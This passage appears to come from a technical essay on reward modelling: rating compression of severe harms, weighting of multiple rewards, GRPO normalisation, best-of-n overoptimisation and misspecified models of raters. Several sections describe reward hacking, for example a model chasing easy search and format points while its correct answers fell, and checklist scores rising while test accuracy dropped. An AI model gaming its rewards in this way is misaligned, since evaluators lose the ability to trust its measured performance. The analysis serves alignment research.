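Money-based training did no better overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on matters of style, as one would hope. The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. Both methods were close to chance on ordinary pairs. Weighting the pairs by stated value uses the same kind of judgment as the training, so the 3.9-point gain under that weighting mainly shows that the model learned what these labelers would pay for. Claude's judgments are a more independent check, and the gain on them was 3.0 points.

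Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more contests won. The difference is 2.1 percentage points, or about ten prompts out of 500, which could be due to chance. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The results also depend heavily on β, the constant that controls how far the model may stray from the reference model. At a β of 0.01, money-based training ranked the preferred answer higher in 65.0% of pairs and DPO did so in 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Whitfill and Slocum take it as a sign of robustness that money-based training never did worse than DPO. However, changing β moved the accuracy of money-based training by 31 points, while the choice of method made a difference of half a point at the main setting of 0.1.

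The comparison also changes both the labels and the loss. The money-based method uses squared error, which stops widening a gap once it reaches the target, while DPO's loss keeps widening it. A run with squared error and the same target for every pair would have shown how much of the gain came from the amounts.

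## How rating errors change the objective

If a customer scores every delivery two points too high, a robot that picks the highest-scoring delivery still picks the right one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that a system can choose correctly from wrong scores. A constant error does matter if the robot can shorten or prolong its task. Other errors change which behaviour scores highest. More ratings help if those errors are random, but not if most raters err in the same direction.

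### Harms too large for the scale

Suppose a customer rates harm from 0 to 10, where 0 means no harm. A late delivery is a nuisance with a true harm of 1, and the customer rates it 3. A kitchen fire is a catastrophe with a true harm of 1,000, and the customer gives it 10, the highest rating available. The robot can follow one of two policies:

| Policy | Expected true harm | Expected rated harm |
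|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a fire, otherwise no harm | 10 | 0.1 |
| Always late | 1 | 3 |

A robot trained on the ratings risks the fire, although doing so causes ten times as much harm on average as the alternative. It would accept any chance of fire below 30%, because the fire is rated 10 and the alternative is rated 3 (0.3 × 10 = 3). If it were trained on the true harms, it would accept only chances below 0.1%.

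The customer put the two harms in the right order and might give the same ratings again, so neither a ranking test nor a consistency check would reveal the error. A power law with an exponent of 0.17 would compress the harms this much even on a scale with no upper limit. The limit makes the compression worse because ratings saturate there, so a fire that burned down the whole street would also get a 10. Asking a million customers like this one would produce the same two averages. If their ratings also contained random errors, the average for the fire would be lower, because nobody can rate it above 10.

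A wider scale can show how much worse a fire is than a late delivery, but only if people use the extra range in proportion. Whitfill and Slocum had labelers name payments out of a fixed total budget for all prompts, which allows much larger ratios than ten grades do. However, ordinary chatbot conversations contain few catastrophes, and very large payments were rare in the data, so the study doesn't show that people would price a fire at a thousand times a late delivery. The bird survey suggests they might not, since payments there barely rose when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

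A developer can also take severe harms out of the sum and set a separate limit on their probability. If the robot must reject any policy with more than a 0.1% chance of fire, it will choose to be late, and raters don't have to express how much worse a fire is. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and 0.1% is right here only because a fire is as bad as a thousand late deliveries. The limit is also hard to check, because the robot would have to make about 3,000 deliveries without a fire before anyone could be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.1%.

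Asking the customer to make one well-chosen comparison would take less effort. The customer would prefer a hundred late deliveries to one fire. This means a fire is more than a hundred times as bad as a late delivery, which contradicts the ratings and is enough to reverse the robot's choice.

### Qualities that count for more than intended

Developers often have people score several qualities separately and then add up the scores. Suppose a developer weights accuracy at 0.75 and style at 0.25, intending accuracy to matter three times as much. Raters give nearly every answer a 7 or 8 for accuracy but use most of the scale for style.

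| | Accuracy | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Answer B | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

B scores higher because its 7-point lead in style adds 1.75 to its total, while A's 1-point lead in accuracy adds 0.75. If the standard deviations across all answers are 0.5 for accuracy and 2.5 for style, and the two are uncorrelated, style accounts for 74% of the variance in the totals.

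The same thing happens in league tables. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. They measure the influence of each by its squared correlation with the total. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, publications have an influence of 0.78. The paper prints 0.016 for each of the others, but its formula gives 0.11, which makes the three add up to 1. So despite the equal weights, publications have seven times the influence of teaching or administration, not the forty-nine times implied by the printed figures.

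Standardising each quality's scores removes this imbalance and would make answer A win in the example above. But correlations between qualities can create a new imbalance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66 after standardising, compared with 0.23 for publications. In most of the six real indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes a method for giving each component its intended share of the variance regardless of the data.

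The developer doesn't always want accuracy and style to have equal influence. If nearly all the answers are equally accurate, accuracy should have little effect on which one scores highest, and standardising the scores would magnify trivial differences. The developer needs to know how many points of style are worth one point of accuracy. To estimate this, the developer can ask people to choose between whole answers, such as A and B, and fit the weights to their choices. Collecting more ratings would help only if some of the spread in the style scores were random, because averaging would reduce that part.

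Training can again change how much each reward counts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), three rewards are added together, and one supplies 91% of the variance behind that standard deviation, so it largely determines how strongly the model learns from all three. *CorrGRPO* corrects the division but keeps the sum, so the reward with the widest spread can still determine which answer scores highest.

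The division also removes information about size. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 receive the same adjustments as two with 0 and 2. Their method standardises each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that wins on two qualities gets twice the adjustment of one that wins on one. But when there are only two answers, a narrow win on a single quality still counts as much as a wide one. With larger groups, the standardised rewards still have the same spread for every prompt, which erases the information that a medical error matters more than a spelling mistake. Some developers leave out the division. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required calling software tools, the model learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format.

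Weights can fail when one quality is much easier to improve than another, because the model tends to pursue the easier one even if its weight is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that could earn separate points for searching a lot, citing sources and following a format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easy reward only when the more important one passes a threshold. They report that this improved the important quality more than giving it a larger weight did. Of the methods tested, this is the closest to a hard limit on severe harm, but it is much weaker, because a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe would lose its other rewards only 1% of the time.

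### Selecting what raters overrated

In best-of-n selection, a program generates n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the scores are right on average, that answer probably isn't as good as its score, because an answer can come top by being good or by being scored too high, and usually both are partly true.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and random error both follow bell curves:

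expected true lead = lead in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose quality and the error in a single rating both have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the top-rated answer's lead over the average answer is then expected to come from rating error. Averaging four independent ratings per answer cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the share of the lead that reflects quality rises from 50% to 80%.

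| Answers generated | Winner's lead in score, one rating each | True lead, one rating each | True lead, four ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.90 |

When each answer has only one rating, picking the highest-rated one from a larger set gives a better answer but a more misleading score. Collecting more ratings per answer also helps, and four ratings for each of 100 answers do almost as well as one rating for each of 1,000.

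Gao and colleagues found a worse pattern in practice. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. As they selected answers more strongly by the small models' scores, the large model's score rose and then fell, which is called overoptimisation. They fitted a curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Random error of the kind in the table can't explain the fall. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

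Training on a checklist of criteria instead of a learned reward can produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate test after about 240 steps and then got worse, while its checklist score kept rising to 72%.

Whether selection eventually does harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for independent errors added to a bounded true quality. With bell-curve errors, quality keeps improving as n grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. If very large errors are common enough, quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because extreme scores are then mostly due to extreme errors.

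Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be worse than choosing at random if bad answers are harder to score. Suppose half the answers are good, with a true value of 1 and rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are bad, with a true value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers gives a good one 59% of the time, compared with 50% at random. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 gives a good one well under 1% of the time, because nearly all the top scores belong to bad answers with large errors. Averaging many ratings would fix this if each rater erred independently, but not if they all made the same mistake, such as being fooled by a convincing but broken program.

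*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise followed by a decline inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. But that holds only under certain conditions, and in real data the decline seems uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower by 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse, by up to 17.1 points. Limiting n raised correctness by 9.2 points on average across the six. Finding the right limit requires knowing which answers are correct, which is easier to determine for code than for a task like serving a drink well.

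More comparisons also raise the best quality that selection can reach, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a large reward model. The best improvement grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest model almost as well and would require 150 million. The trend persisted when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. The labels had no systematic errors relative to the large model, so the experiment did not test ratings that err consistently in one direction.

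Fresh ratings of the system's newest outputs help more directly, because they cover the unfamiliar answers that selection finds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. In Gao and colleagues' formula, going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

Another remedy is to allow for uncertainty in the reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. If three models give a familiar answer 6, 6 and 7 and a strange one 10, 9 and 2, the strange answer has the higher average but the lower minimum, so a cautious system would choose the familiar one. Gui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that using such groups of models reduces some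 forms of overoptimisation. However, comparing scores can't reveal an error that all the models learned from the same ratings, such as a 10 that every rater gave the kitchen fire.

Open-ended scales allow very large errors, and whether these make selection riskier depends on the kind of error. If people misjudge every amount by a random factor, taking logarithms turns the errors into a bell curve without changing which answer ranks highest, and selection still works. Selection becomes risky when poor answers occasionally receive enormous amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a typing mistake.

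### When the learner misreads the rater

A learner could undo the compression in the fire example and recover the true harms if it knew how the customer turns harm into ratings. Suppose each extra rating point means about 2.7 times as much harm, so that a rating of 3 means a harm of 1 and a rating of 10 means a harm of 1,000. If the customer gives the fire a 9 by mistake, the learner infers a harm of 373 instead of 1,000. A wrong guess about the multiplier would distort every harm the learner recovers.

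Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much such mistakes matter. Their learner infers rewards from demonstrations instead of ratings, but it also relies on a model of the person. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, however close the assumed model is to a person's real behaviour, the learner's squared error can still be more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person for whom this happens by changing the behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and real people are unlikely to behave that way.

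Their second result is more reassuring:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c measures how sharply the person's likely actions narrow down the reward. If c stays above zero, halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the error in the reward. Roughly, this requires that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule. A rating scale also breaks it at the top end, because a 10 is almost equally likely for a harm of 1,000 or 1,000,000. There c is close to zero, so the guarantee is useless for the most serious harms.

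In their experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Some of the people were simulated, and were short-sighted or underestimated how often a move would go wrong. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it had to predict, while anyone modelling real raters must first work out which changes would make the model more accurate.

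More data from the same person doesn't correct a wrong model of that person. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that modeling the person incorrectly did much more damage than the person's irrationality itself. If someone sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a small nearby reward, a learner that assumes they plan well will infer that the distant reward can't be much larger, and every further demonstration will reinforce that mistake.

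The usual model of comparisons, in which people judge clips by total reward, has a similar weakness. Knox and colleagues prove that under this model, even infinitely many comparisons may fail to identify the reward function. This can happen if people never make mistakes or if each clip contains a single step. If people judge by regret instead, the comparisons always contain enough information to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, provided the learner knows that they are judging by regret.

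Very strong preferences cause a different problem, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Nobody has compared A with B, so the model must infer that preference from the other two. The table shows how the inferred preference depends on the preference the model learns between A and C.

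| Learned preference for A over C | Implied preference for A over B |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

(The paper prints 96% in the last row, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Near 100%, a tiny change in the probability corresponds to a large change in the reward gap. Choices between a nuisance and a catastrophe have probabilities this close to 100%, so the model is least reliable when the stakes are highest. If the model is right, more comparisons would help, but it would take a very large number of them.

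Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They held one preference at 99% and varied another in steps of five percentage points. Some of the trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data, though not always where the theory predicted. Developers can weaken very strong preferences to make the model more stable, but it then represents those preferences less accurately. Asking raters to rank three or more options should also reduce the sensitivity, but it gives them more work.

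Ratings can stabilise the reward gap between two outcomes. If raters give the fire a 10 and the late delivery a 3, the target difference is 7, whether 98% or 99.99% of people would choose the late delivery. But that difference is far too small, so the developer still needs comparisons such as one fire against a hundred late deliveries. Fageot and colleagues' simulations and NVIDIA's best reward model give some support for combining the two kinds of feedback. But those tests mainly checked rankings, so a model could do well on them while still treating a fire as about three times as bad as a late delivery.
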